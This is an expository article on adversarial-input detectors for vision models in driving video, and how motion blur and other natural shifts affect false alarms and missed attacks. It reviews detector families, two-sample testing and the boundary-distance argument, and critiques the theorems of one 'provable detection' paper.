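# Adversarial-Input Detectors under Motion Blur and Other Natural Shifts in Video

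## Adversarial detectors and motion blur: the basics

A camera behind a car's windscreen takes perhaps 30 pictures, or frames, every second. Each frame goes to an object detector, a model that finds the objects in an image and draws a labelled box around each one. People can fool such models on purpose, with stickers on a road sign or tiny changes to the pixel values, so the car may also run an adversarial detector. This second program checks each frame for signs that someone has altered the input to make the object detector go wrong. Researchers developed most adversarial detectors on sharp still photographs. When a car turns a corner at dusk, the frames are blurred, and the adversarial detector may miss attacks or flag blurred frames that no one has tampered with.

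*AD²* (2026) describes an adversarial detector for driving that takes the current and previous camera images and classifies them as benign or as one of three known attacks. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes a simpler detector for traffic signs, which counts the shapes in an image and raises an alarm if there are more than a set number. Its test set included 476 harmless and 1,158 attacked images taken from a moving vehicle.

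### What counts as an attack

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example in its glossary as a modified input that makes a machine learning model misclassify or misbehave once the model is in use. Taken literally, this would include replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, exclude such replacements by adding human perception to the definition. The model must give different answers to the original and altered images, a human must give the same answer to both, and the human-perceived distance between the images must stay below a threshold.

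In practice researchers replace the human with a number, the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). An ordinary digital image stores brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8 means the attacker may change no pixel value by more than 8. The attack is then an optimisation problem, which is to find the image $\hat{x}$ that maximises $\log P(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x})$ while $\|x - \hat{x}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. Here $x$ is the original image, $\hat{y}$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants, and the double bars stand for the largest change to any pixel. The approximate method that needs the least compute, the fast gradient sign method, checks whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, then moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. Stronger methods take many small steps and clip the result back into the budget after each one. Budgets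 have stayed in the same range for years. Early work used 1 to 6, and *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses 2 to 8.

An adversarial patch is plainly visible. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues printed a colourful sticker and placed it on a table next to a banana. The classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. To make the sticker work in any scene, they optimised it over many images, pasting it in at random positions, sizes and rotations. The attacker can change the pixels inside the patch by any amount, but the patch covers only part of the image. Brown and colleagues warned that defences built against small changes might not work against such patches. *DPatch* (2018) applied the idea to object detectors. NIST notes that these are harder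 to attack than classifiers because the attacker has to fool many candidate boxes at different scales, and a physical attack must also work despite changes in distance, angle and light and the limits of the camera. Motion blur is one of those limits, and Brown and colleagues did not include it among the random transformations they used to train their patch.

### The signals adversarial detectors use

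Most adversarial detectors compute a score for each input and flag the input if its score exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacked inputs flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of benign inputs flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. This equals the chance that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

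The field began around 2017 with a handful of ideas about what a detector's score should measure. The most direct was to train a classifier on attacked images. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) froze a trained image classifier, attached a small subnetwork to one of its inner layers, and trained the subnetwork to tell ordinary images from attacked copies. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel-wide photographs in ten classes, the subnetwork was right more than 80% of the time against every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%. On larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, it was right at least 85% of the time, except against one weak setting of one attack, where it did no better than chance. A subnetwork trained on weak perturbations also caught stronger ones of the same kind, but training on strong ones helped little against weak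 ones. An attacker who targeted both the classifier and the subnetwork could push the subnetwork's accuracy close to chance, but retraining it against such attacks brought its accuracy back above 70%.

Metzen and colleagues had semi-autonomous systems in mind, where an alarm would switch off autonomous operation and call for a human. False alarms would be disruptive in such systems, but their figures give little information about false alarms in bad conditions, because the benign half of every test set consisted of the unmodified originals. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, pointed out almost immediately that nobody knew how the subnetwork would respond to random noise.

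Feinman and colleagues' own method belongs to a family that uses feature statistics. A neural network turns an image into a long list of numbers, called features, and training images of the same class tend to have similar features. Feinman and colleagues measured how densely the training images' features cluster around those of a new input. They also measured the network's uncertainty by running it 50 times with random parts switched off and checking how much its answers varied. Unusually for the time, they counted noisy images as benign along with clean ones, and still reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.93.

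Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, gave the family its best-known form. They fitted a bell-shaped cloud to the features of each class and scored an input by its distance from the nearest cloud:

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $f(x)$ are the features of the input, $\mu_c$ is the centre of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how features spread around the class centres, so that a deviation counts for more in a direction where training images vary little. A low $M$ means an abnormal input. At a false alarm rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, this score flagged 95.8% of images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, one of the strongest then available, against 82.9% for the best earlier statistic. At the same false alarm rate, the same kind of score also flagged 90.9% of unaltered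 photographs from a collection the classifier was not trained on. Lee and colleagues presented this as an advantage, since one score can detect all kinds of abnormal input. It is a concern for a camera on a car, because a blurred frame is also abnormal if the training images were sharp. *AEGIS* (2026) adds that feature statistics often become less effective on deeper networks and more complex data.

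Some detectors transform the image slightly and check whether the model's output changes. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) compared the output before and after simplifying the image, such as by using coarser colours or smoothing. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, used a mirror flip, a 5% zoom or a shift. Flipping a correctly classified photograph of a dog hardly changes the class probabilities, but flipping an adversarial example changes them substantially. The method scores this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. On ImageNet, the flip gave an AUROC of 0.966 against attacks designed to cause any wrong answer, and close to 1 in some other settings.

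The method did much worse against an attacker who knew how it worked. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, every such attack got past the plain flip test. A version that concentrated on the few most likely classes let 53% through and forced the attacker to make visible changes. Bahat and colleagues built the method to find ordinary mistakes as well as attacks, and their more important finding for blurred video is that ordinary mistakes also raised the score, though by less than attacks did. If blur makes a model less certain, that alone should raise the score.

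These families are still in use. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) groups earlier work in much the same way, then adds a check on whether successive layers of the network agree. Some recent detectors ignore the model and measure only the pixels. *FeatureLens* (2025) computes 51 image statistics but relies mostly on those describing spatial frequency and gradients (how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel). *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) uses only a gradient measure. On one standard test photograph, with a perturbation budget of 16, the measure rose four- to fivefold under the fast gradient sign method and about twofold under an iterative attack, while a smooth perturbation of equal size changed it by less than 1%. Video detectors can also check temporal consistency, flagging a frame when the model's output differs from the output predicted from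 neighbouring frames.

Each of these scores measures something unusual about the input or the model's response to it, not whether someone intended to deceive the model. The method depends on such anomalies being rare in benign images, an assumption that is less safe when the camera moves. The early studies also tested classifiers almost entirely, which give one label to a whole image, so their figures do not carry over directly to an object detector that outputs dozens of boxes per frame.

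### How motion blurs a frame

A frame records an interval of time, however short. While the shutter is open the sensor adds up the light that reaches each pixel, and if the scene moves across the sensor meanwhile, each pixel collects light from several points of the scene. Nah, Kim and Lee (2016), in *Deep Multi-scale Convolutional Neural Network for Dynamic Scene Deblurring*, write the blurred image $B$ as

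$$B = g\left(\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,dt\right) \approx g\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=0}^{M-1} S[i]\right)$$

where $T$ is the exposure time, $S(t)$ is the sharp image at moment $t$, and $g$ is the curve by which the camera converts light into pixel values. The right-hand side says that one can imitate the process by averaging $M$ sharp frames in quick succession. Nah and colleagues did so with a camera that takes 240 frames a second, averaging 7 to 13 at a time.

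Blur length is the distance in pixels that a point travels across the image during one exposure:

$$\text{blur length} = \text{image speed} \times \text{exposure time}$$

A scene moving across the image at 600 pixels per second blurs by 10 pixels during a 1/60-second exposure. The scene moves at roughly that speed when a car takes a right-angled corner in three seconds, if its camera's image is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees. In bright sun the camera can cut the exposure to 1/1000 second, which reduces the blur on the same corner to 0.6 pixels, too little to notice. Blur therefore tends to occur in poor light, when exposures are long and the image is already noisy.

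Motion blur averages pixels along the direction of motion, which removes fine detail in that direction but can leave the frame sharp in the perpendicular direction. Alternating light and dark stripes, each one pixel wide and perpendicular to the motion, vanish under a 10-pixel blur because each average covers five light and five dark pixels. A random pattern that changes each pixel by 8 up or down shrinks to a typical size of about 2.5, because averaging ten independent values reduces their typical size by a factor of the square root of ten. Stripes parallel to the motion survive because each average covers pixels of the same brightness.

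Ordinary motion blur can change pixel values by far more than an attacker needs to fool a model. For example, a 10-pixel blur across an edge between a dark region at level 100 and a bright region at level 200 turns the step into a ramp. On the dark side, the pixel nearest the edge rises by 45 levels, and the next ones rise by 35, 25, 15 and 5. Values on the bright side fall by the same amounts, and the change at the edge itself is 50 levels. Eight of the ten pixels change by more than the attacker's budget of 8 levels, so the size of the pixel change cannot be what distinguishes an attack from blur.

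This calculation averages pixel values directly, but pixel values are a nonlinear function $g$ of the amount of light. Nah and colleagues approximate $g$ by raising light to the power 1/2.2. With that correction, the middle of the ramp is about 160 instead of 150, so the dark side changes by up to 60 levels and the bright side by up to 40. The conclusion still holds, but a simulation that averages pixel values directly will get the details of real blur slightly wrong.

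Synthetic blur may also get the geometry wrong. The usual method applies the same blur to the whole image, as if the camera had moved sideways in front of a flat wall. Nah and colleagues show a person walking against a still background. Averaging high-speed frames blurs only the person, while the usual method blurs the background too. From a car, a nearby signpost crosses the image much faster than a distant building, so one frame can contain several blur lengths.

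### Where the attack enters

Blur and attack can come in either order, and the order matters a good deal. Write $K$ for the blurring, $S$ for the sharp scene, $\delta$ for a digital perturbation and $p$ for the change that a printed patch makes to the scene. Leaving the camera's curve aside, an attacker who breaks into the data stream between camera and model produces

$$x = KS + \delta$$

The camera has already done its smearing, and the perturbation goes on top at full strength and full sharpness. Someone who sticks a patch on a road sign produces

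$$x = K(S + p)$$

and the camera smears the patch along with everything else. Its fine detail suffers as any fine detail would, and its broad areas of colour largely survive.

For convenience, laboratories often test another arrangement, $K(S + \delta)$, in which they attack a sharp image digitally and then blur the result. This is roughly what happens when someone uploads an attacked picture and a website resizes or compresses it, but not what happens in a moving camera, where no digital perturbation exists until after the exposure. Blurring the attacked image also weakens the attack before it reaches the detector. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* tested this order on programs that recognise AI-generated pictures, using Gaussian blur (an even softening in all directions) and JPEG compression. A little distortion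 slightly improved the programs' performance by damaging the perturbation, but more distortion cancelled the gain because the programs handle degraded pictures poorly. In general, the attacked images still fooled them. Good results from this kind of test are weak evidence of how well a detector would handle a digital attack on a camera's output, where the perturbation arrives intact.

### Two ways to fail

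An adversarial detector on a moving camera can flag benign blurred frames as adversarial. The cause depends on the family of detector. A subnetwork trained only on sharp originals and their attacked copies has had no benign blurred examples, so its training doesn't determine how it will classify them. A feature-distance score rises when blur moves a frame's features away from the clusters formed by sharp training images. A score based on changes in the model's output rises when blur leaves two answers nearly tied.

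How bad this can get depends on the kind of degradation. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports an adversarial detector for still deepfake images (synthetic pictures of people) with an AUROC of up to 0.981 and a false alarm rate below 0.5% on clean fakes. In a test on 24,404 images like those it would meet in use, false alarms were almost certain on genuine photographs saved as low-quality JPEGs. Compression left a signature nearly identical to that of an attack, with a similarity above 0.92 on a scale where 1 is identical. Gaussian blur did less harm. A very light blur scored 0.765, which the study counts as a grey zone, and a somewhat stronger one scored 0.674, which it counts as distinct. So a detector's response to compression does not predict its response to blur, or vice versa, and Gaussian blur only approximates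 the one-directional smear from a moving camera.

The opposite failure is to miss attacks in blurred frames. A score that relies on gradients or fine texture is likely to fail this way. Blur lowers the gradients of the scene, so an attacked blurred frame may score no higher than a sharp benign frame full of leaves and gravel, and a threshold set to accept the benign frame will accept the attacked one too. With a printed patch, blur also removes some of the detail that an adversarial detector might have used to recognise it. But if the patch is too blurred to fool the object detector, the frame is no longer an adversarial example, and failing to flag it need not count as a miss. Metzen and colleagues applied the same logic when they tested attackers who knew about the subnetwork, leaving out altered images that failed to fool the classifier.

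The detector's threshold affects both false alarms and missed attacks. Suppose blur adds the same amount to every frame's score, attacked or benign. The AUROC on blurred frames is then the same as on sharp ones, because the ranking of the frames doesn't change. But a threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate on sharp frames may now flag a large share of benign blurred frames, and even 1% means a false alarm about every three seconds at 30 frames a second. Raising the threshold would reduce these alarms but miss more attacks in sharp frames. Reporting only the AUROC can hide this problem. The relevant figures for a car are the false alarm rate and the missed attack rate at one fixed threshold, measured separately on sharp and blurred frames.

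### Scores for object detectors, and the standard corruptions

Object detectors have their own score, mean average precision (mAP), which *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) explains. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with a true box, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is high enough. Ranking the predictions by confidence and moving down the list gives a curve of precision (the share of predicted boxes that are correct) against recall (the share of true objects found). The area under the curve is the average precision for one class of object, and mAP is the mean over all classes. The common version also averages over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95.

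The usual test set is COCO, which, according to *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025), contains 328,000 images with 80 object categories and an average of 7.7 objects per image. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) reports an mAP of 48.6 out of 100 for YOLO26s, a small model fast enough for live video. The same model scores 65.8 when an overlap of 0.5 is enough to count as a correct detection, but only 29.5 on small objects under the stricter standard used for the 48.6 figure. Attacks and blur both lower mAP, so a drop in mAP shows that the object detector is doing worse but not why, and it doesn't directly measure the performance of the adversarial detector running beside it.

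Most laboratories that need degraded images use the common corruptions from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Its ImageNet-C dataset applies 15 kinds of synthetic degradation to the ImageNet validation photographs, each at five severities, making 75 versions. Four of the 15 are blurs: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom. The others cover noise, weather, and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10 images, which are so small that a 10-pixel blur would span almost a third of the picture. A companion set, ImageNet-P, has sequences of more than 30 frames, including some with motion blur, but it makes each sequence from one still photograph.

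Hendrycks and Dietterich designed these sets to measure the average accuracy of classifiers over many accidental degradations. They contrast this with adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst perturbation an attacker can find within a budget. Researchers on adversarial detectors instead use the images as benign but degraded inputs that a detector should not flag. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses the CIFAR version this way. It lists motion blur among the benchmark's corruptions, tabulates results for Gaussian noise (an accuracy of 96.43% and an AUROC of 0.99), and concludes that the method does not mistake natural corruptions for attacks. The noise figures don't support that conclusion for motion blur, because noise adds fine detail to an image and blur removes it.

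## Can blur and attack be told apart in principle?

Results for noise say little about blur, but a mathematical argument might settle the matter without an experiment. What counts is the overlap between the frames an attacker would produce and the blurred frames the camera would produce anyway. Write $A$ and $B$ for these two probability distributions. Every adversarial detector, whatever it computes, satisfies

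$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate} \le \mathrm{TV}(A,B)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $A$ and $B$ assign to any one set of frames. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The inequality holds because the frames that an adversarial detector flags are themselves one such set. Nobody can calculate this distance for real video, so the arguments for and against separability approach it indirectly.

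### A test for difference, not intent

Many adversarial detectors look for departures from clean data. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, make this explicit by treating detection as a two-sample test, the statistician's method for deciding whether two batches of data come from the same source. The defender keeps a reference set $X$ of clean images and collects incoming images into a window $Y$. If $\mathbb{P}$ is the distribution behind the reference set and $\mathbb{Q}$ the distribution behind the window, the test chooses between

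$$H_0: \mathbb{P} = \mathbb{Q} \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_1: \mathbb{P} \ne \mathbb{Q}$$

$H_0$ is the null hypothesis, that the window is clean. Rejecting it raises the alarm.

The test needs a number $T$ that measures how different the two sets are, and a threshold for it. The threshold comes from shuffling. The program pools all the images, deals them out at random into two sets of the original sizes, computes $T$ again, and repeats this $R$ times. If the window really is clean, the true division into reference and window is just one more random deal, and its $T$ has no reason to stand out. The alarm goes off if

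$$\frac{1 + \#\{r : T_r \ge T\}}{R+1} \le \alpha$$

where $T_r$ is the value from shuffle $r$. With 99 shuffles and $\alpha$ at 5%, this means that at most four shuffles gave a value as large as the real one. Zhou and colleagues prove that the chance of a false alarm on a clean window is then at most $\alpha$, however few images it contains.

Earlier tests of this kind compared average features. Zhou and colleagues use two other statistics in their test, USAD, because attacked images can have unusual features without shifting the average much. The first, $(V_X - V_Y)^2$, compares how widely the features spread. The spread $V$ of a set is one minus the average similarity between pairs of images, where similarity is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For the second, USAD adds slight random noise to each image 200 times and records how its features vary. Attacked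 images tend to lie near a decision boundary, where a little noise can change the features a lot. USAD combines the two statistics, allowing for how they vary together on clean images. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 4 and $\alpha$ at 5%, it flagged practically every window of ten attacked images, against 29% for an earlier test based on averages. It was less sensitive to brief attacks, flagging 35% of windows in which ten of the 50 images were attacked.

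The proof covers only the case where $\mathbb{P}$ and $\mathbb{Q}$ are equal. $T$ has no term for the presence of an attacker or for whether the classifier made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that "benign shifts that alter the same properties may also be detected". Motion blur could plausibly alter both properties, by removing the detail that distinguishes the features of different scenes and by bringing images closer to a decision boundary. Because the spread statistic squares the difference, a fall in spread makes a window more likely to be flagged, just as a rise does.

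Video causes a further problem even when every frame is sharp, because the proof assumes that the images are independent draws. Fifty consecutive frames cover 1.7 seconds of one street, so their features will be much more alike than those of fifty reference images from all over a city. This similarity alone could raise an alarm. Even if the assumptions held, a 5% false alarm rate per window would mean about two false alarms a minute.

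Adding blurred frames to the reference set would not be enough. If a car spends a tenth of its time turning and a tenth of the reference frames are blurred to match, a window recorded mid-turn is blurred throughout, so $\mathbb{P}$ and $\mathbb{Q}$ still differ. The defender would first need to measure the blur in each window, then compare the window with reference frames blurred to the same degree.

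Zhou and colleagues found that newly collected, unblurred photographs caused somewhat more false alarms than the nominal 5%, so they suggest a different fix. The program would test whether the distributions differ by more than an acceptable amount, set from examples of harmless shifts, rather than whether they differ at all. The researchers have not proved a guarantee for this version. The test works only if attacks change the statistics more than harmless shifts do, and there is no mathematical reason to expect that when the harmless shift is a long blur.

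### Errors in noise and the distance to the boundary

A second reason for doubt is that adversarial examples may not be a special kind of input. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that they have the same origin as the mistakes classifiers make on noisy images.

The argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, whose boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Take an image $x_0$ that the classifier gets right, at distance $d$ from the boundary, and let $w$ be the direction of length 1 that points straight at the boundary. Now add noise $z$, which changes each of the $n$ pixel values by an independent Gaussian amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier gets the noisy image wrong if the noise carries it past the boundary, which happens when $w \cdot z > d$. The noise has $n$ components,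 but $w \cdot z$ is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$, whichever way $w$ points. The error rate $\mu$ is therefore

$$\mu = P(w \cdot z > d) = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.1 (about 25 levels on the 0 to 255 scale), and the classifier gets 1% of noisy versions wrong. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the boundary is about 0.23 from the original image. The typical length of the noise is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer to the original than a typical noisy image is. Moving a distance of 0.23 could mean changing every value by only about one brightness level, well within a perturbation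 budget of 8. For a larger image, such as a colour frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels, the same $\sigma$ and error rate would give noise with a length of about 166, but the boundary would still be at 0.23.

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula against trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with an iterative attack. Most distances were close to the formula's predictions. Noise with a $\sigma$ of 0.08 made the network misclassify one panda photograph as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicted such an error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack allowed to cause any misclassification found an error at 0.024, so the formula can greatly overstate the distance to the nearest error of any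 kind.

They also used a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape. If noise around an image causes errors at a rate $\mu$ below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The theorem bounds distances from the noisy images, whereas the formula for a linear classifier gives the distance from the clean image.

In the two-dimensional slices of image space that Ford and colleagues drew, an error found by attack and an error found by random noise lay in the same connected region. The difference was that the attack error was closer to the clean image. An adversarial detector doesn't have the clean image, so it can't measure that distance. It could still separate a picture with 25 levels of random noise from one altered by a single level by measuring the noise, since only the first is visibly noisy.

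The formula does not apply to blur, because it assumes the noise is equally strong in every direction. Blur moves an image to one point, $x_0 + b$, which depends on the image and on the length and angle of the blur. Varying the length and angle traces out a two-dimensional surface in 3,072-dimensional space. If a linear classifier gets the blurred image wrong, then $w \cdot b > d$, which implies only that $d$ is less than the length of $b$. A blur that changes pixel values by about 25 levels has a length of about 5.5, the same as the noise in the example. An error under that blur shows only that the boundary is closer than 5.5, whereas a 1% error rate under the noise places it at 0.23.

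The formula does apply to noise on top of a frame that is already blurred, which is the usual situation in poor light. Let $x_0$ now be a blurred frame that a linear classifier still gets right. If blur had raised the error rate in the same noise from 1% to 10%, the distance from the frame to the decision boundary would have fallen from 0.23 to 0.13. An attacker would then need a perturbation little more than half as large. Smaller perturbations are generally harder to detect, so blur could help an attacker who did nothing to cause it.

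### When the attacker chooses the blur

An attacker can also use motion blur to fool a classifier. *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes ABBA, a program that adds simulated motion blur to a photograph, chosen to make a classifier mislabel it. The results look like ordinary pictures of a moving object, and they fooled Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier. Neural networks trained to remove blur worked less well on these images than on ordinary motion blur. A version that could blur every pixel differently also had a high success rate, but its pictures looked unnatural.

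The digital version of ABBA may leave a trace, because it can give some moments of the exposure more weight than others, while a real sensor weights them all equally. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such blur may not exist in the real world. For their physical version, they fixed the weights to be equal and optimised only the camera's movement. They tested it in AirSim, a simulator that let them control the camera precisely, and ran a preliminary trial with a mobile phone.

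A frame from the phone is a genuine motion-blurred photograph, so it contains no forged pixels for an adversarial detector to find. The same would apply if an attacker could shake a car's camera or interfere with its stabilisation. Comparing the blur in a frame with the car's speed and the camera's exposure time might expose blur added by software, but not blur caused by real camera movement.

A simple calculation shows what detection would cost in this case. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of naturally blurred frames fool the model, and that an attacker produces frames exactly like those. The attacked frames are then a random sample of the model's natural failures, so an adversarial detector flags both at the same rate:

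$$\text{false alarm rate} \ge q \times \text{detection rate}$$

If $q$ is 2%, a detector that catches 95% of attacks must flag at least 1.9% of benign blurred frames, or about one every two seconds at 30 frames a second while the blur lasts. That may be acceptable, because these false alarms fall on frames that the model gets wrong, where a warning is useful even without an attack.

The total variation distance in this example is $1-q$, or 0.98, so almost perfect separation is possible in principle. It may not be possible in practice, because a detector would have to recognise the model's mistakes without knowing the right answers. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work which found that detecting individual adversarial examples is nearly as hard as building a classifier that resists them.

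Whether blur counts as an attack can vary even within a single study. *Provable Adversarial Detection* lists mild Gaussian blur as an attack but treats the blurs in the common-corruptions benchmark as benign. Its adversarial detector flagged 73% of the Gaussian-blurred CIFAR-10 images and had an accuracy of 85.7% on blurred and clean images combined, its lowest for any of 13 attacks. The detector would have given the same pictures the same scores if a slightly unfocused lens had produced them, and the 73% would then have been a false alarm rate.

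### The traces that optimisation leaves

The case that blur and attack can be told apart is stronger when the attacker adds a small perturbation instead of choosing the blur, because such a perturbation is very unlikely to arise by chance. In the linear example, the attack has a length of 0.23 and points straight at the boundary. A random change of the same length typically moves the image only 0.004 in that direction, because its length is spread over 3,072 dimensions. To cross the boundary, its movement in that direction would have to be 55 standard deviations from the mean. If such a small change has altered the classifier's output, someone has almost certainly optimised it against the model.

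An adversarial detector can't measure the change directly, so it has to rely on side effects such as instability. If an attack stops just past the boundary, adding noise with a $\sigma$ of 0.1 returns about half of the noisy copies to the original answer. For a clean image at a distance of 0.23 from the boundary, the same noise changes the answer for only 1% of copies. USAD's second statistic measures this kind of difference.

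However, blur can also make a benign frame unstable. If it moves the frame to within 0.05 of the boundary, about 31% of the frame's noisy copies will change class. An attacker can avoid this instability by pushing an image further past the boundary. At 0.23 past it, the image is as stable as the clean one was. Reaching that point takes a perturbation of 0.47, or about two levels per pixel value, which is well within a budget of 8.

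Real networks give the attacker less freedom than this linear example, as Zhou and colleagues found when they tested attacks designed to fool the classifier and suppress the test statistics at once. For windows of ten CIFAR-10 images, the detection rate of the spread statistic alone fell from 100% to 19%. The combined test still flagged 82% of these windows, and nearly all windows of 20 images. Against a different attack, which optimised each image for longer, the combined test flagged only 45% of windows of 50 images, and an adversarial detector that judged images one at a time caught none. Traces of optimisation are thus hard to remove from a whole batch of images, but nothing in these experiments suggests that they are unavoidable.

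### A claim that attacks must leave a trace

*Provable Adversarial Detection* claims to prove that they are unavoidable. Its method looks for a mismatch between the network's features for an image and a coarsened version of the image's pixels. To coarsen the pixels, the program multiplies each value by $10^k$, rounds down, and replaces the result with the prime just below or just above, according to a secret key. With $k = 2$, 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the value changes to 0.37 or 0.41. A perturbation from 0.38 to 0.385 has no effect on the result. With $k = 4$, neighbouring primes in this range are never more than 36 apart, so the rounding moves a value by less than one level on the 0 to 255 scale, and the coarsened image is very close to the original.

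The idea is that a small attack hardly changes the pixels but moves the features a long way towards the wrong class. The image's nearest neighbours in pixel space and in feature space should then form different patterns. The method compares these patterns using the Gromov–Wasserstein (GW) distance, which matches two sets of points so that the distances within one set resemble the distances within the other as closely as possible. Only distances within each set matter, so the sets can come from different spaces. The method computes GW distances and differences in the neighbours' class labels at two scales, and passes the resulting six numbers to a classifier trained on clean and attacked images.

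The theory gives an upper limit on the GW distance for clean images and a lower limit for attacked ones, each holding with high probability under its assumptions:

$$\mathrm{GW}^2_{\text{clean}} \le 4\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)(U_1+U_2)^2, \qquad \mathrm{GW}^2_{\text{attacked}} \ge 2\theta(1-\theta)\,(\gamma - D)_+^2$$

Here $K$ is the number of neighbours, and $U_1$ and $U_2$ are upper limits on the radius of a clean image's neighbourhood in the feature and pixel descriptions. For the attacked image, the proof divides the neighbours in feature space into an inner and an outer group. $\theta$ is the share in the outer group, and $\gamma$ is the gap in distance between the groups. $D$ is the largest distance between any two neighbours in the pixel description, and the plus sign means a negative value of $\gamma - D$ counts as zero.

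Detection is guaranteed only if the lower limit for attacked images exceeds the upper limit for clean ones. The study uses eight neighbours. With the most favourable split, $\theta = 1/2$, the condition becomes

$$\gamma - D > \sqrt{7}\,(U_1+U_2) \approx 2.65\,(U_1+U_2)$$

This is hard to satisfy. The study reports a measured $\gamma$ of 3.567, but two 32-pixel-wide images whose values typically differ by 25 levels are about 5.5 apart in the pixel description. If any two of the eight neighbours differ by that much, $\gamma - D$ is negative and the lower limit is zero. Under the paper's definition of distance, the theorem would then guarantee nothing for such images, however well the program performs in practice.

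The paper also claims that the guaranteed gap grows with the number of pixels and with the square of the perturbation budget, but this doesn't follow from its assumptions. The relevant assumption puts an upper limit on how far a perturbation moves the features on average, so it cannot show that an attack moves them far. In the step that connects $\gamma$ to the neighbourhood of the clean image, a larger perturbation lowers the guaranteed value of $\gamma$.

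The limit on $D$ also assumes that the image keeps the same nearest neighbours in the pixel description after the perturbation. This is plausible when no pixel changes by more than 8 levels, but much less so when blur changes the pixels along an edge by 50. The corresponding limit for the feature description makes the same assumption, which conflicts with the idea that an attack moves the image into a different class.

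The theorems also do not distinguish attacks from accidental changes. They define an adversarial perturbation as any change within the budget, whether or not anyone optimised it or it fooled the classifier. A theorem that guaranteed a large GW distance for every such change would also guarantee it for harmless noise of the same size, and so would predict false alarms. The study reports that Gaussian noise does not cause false alarms. Something outside the theorems must therefore be separating noise from attacks, perhaps the final classifier, which was trained on attacked examples. The theory also does not explain why evenly spaced levels give an accuracy of only 62%, compared with 94% for primes, since the proofs use only the size of the gaps between primes.

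*Provable Adversarial Detection* lists Gaussian blur as a weak point. Blur distorts the features and the pixels in similar ways, which reduces the mismatch that the method relies on. This could help with benign blurred frames, since a small mismatch raises no alarm. An attack added after the exposure should still move the features much more than the pixels. But the method would compare the blurred, attacked frame with neighbours drawn from sharp images, and the theory doesn't predict how large the mismatch would then be.

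### What is proved and what is measured

The firm mathematical results are narrow. The limit on USAD's false alarms holds for independent images from the same distribution as the reference set. The half-space formula is exact for a linear classifier in Gaussian noise, and the theorem about noisy images holds for any classifier. If an attacker can reproduce the model's natural failures, the minimum false alarm rate also follows mathematically. The inequalities in *Provable Adversarial Detection* depend on assumptions about neighbourhoods that blur is likely to break, and don't prove that every attack is detectable.

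The other claims are supported by experiments, not proofs. They are that real networks behave roughly like the linear model in noise, that attacked images have unusual spread and instability, that natural-looking blur can fool a classifier, and that comparing features with pixels exposes many attacks. Most of these experiments used digitally altered versions of sharp still images. None of the proofs covers a perturbation added to a frame already blurred by motion.

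## Laboratory tests of adversarial detectors on corrupted still images

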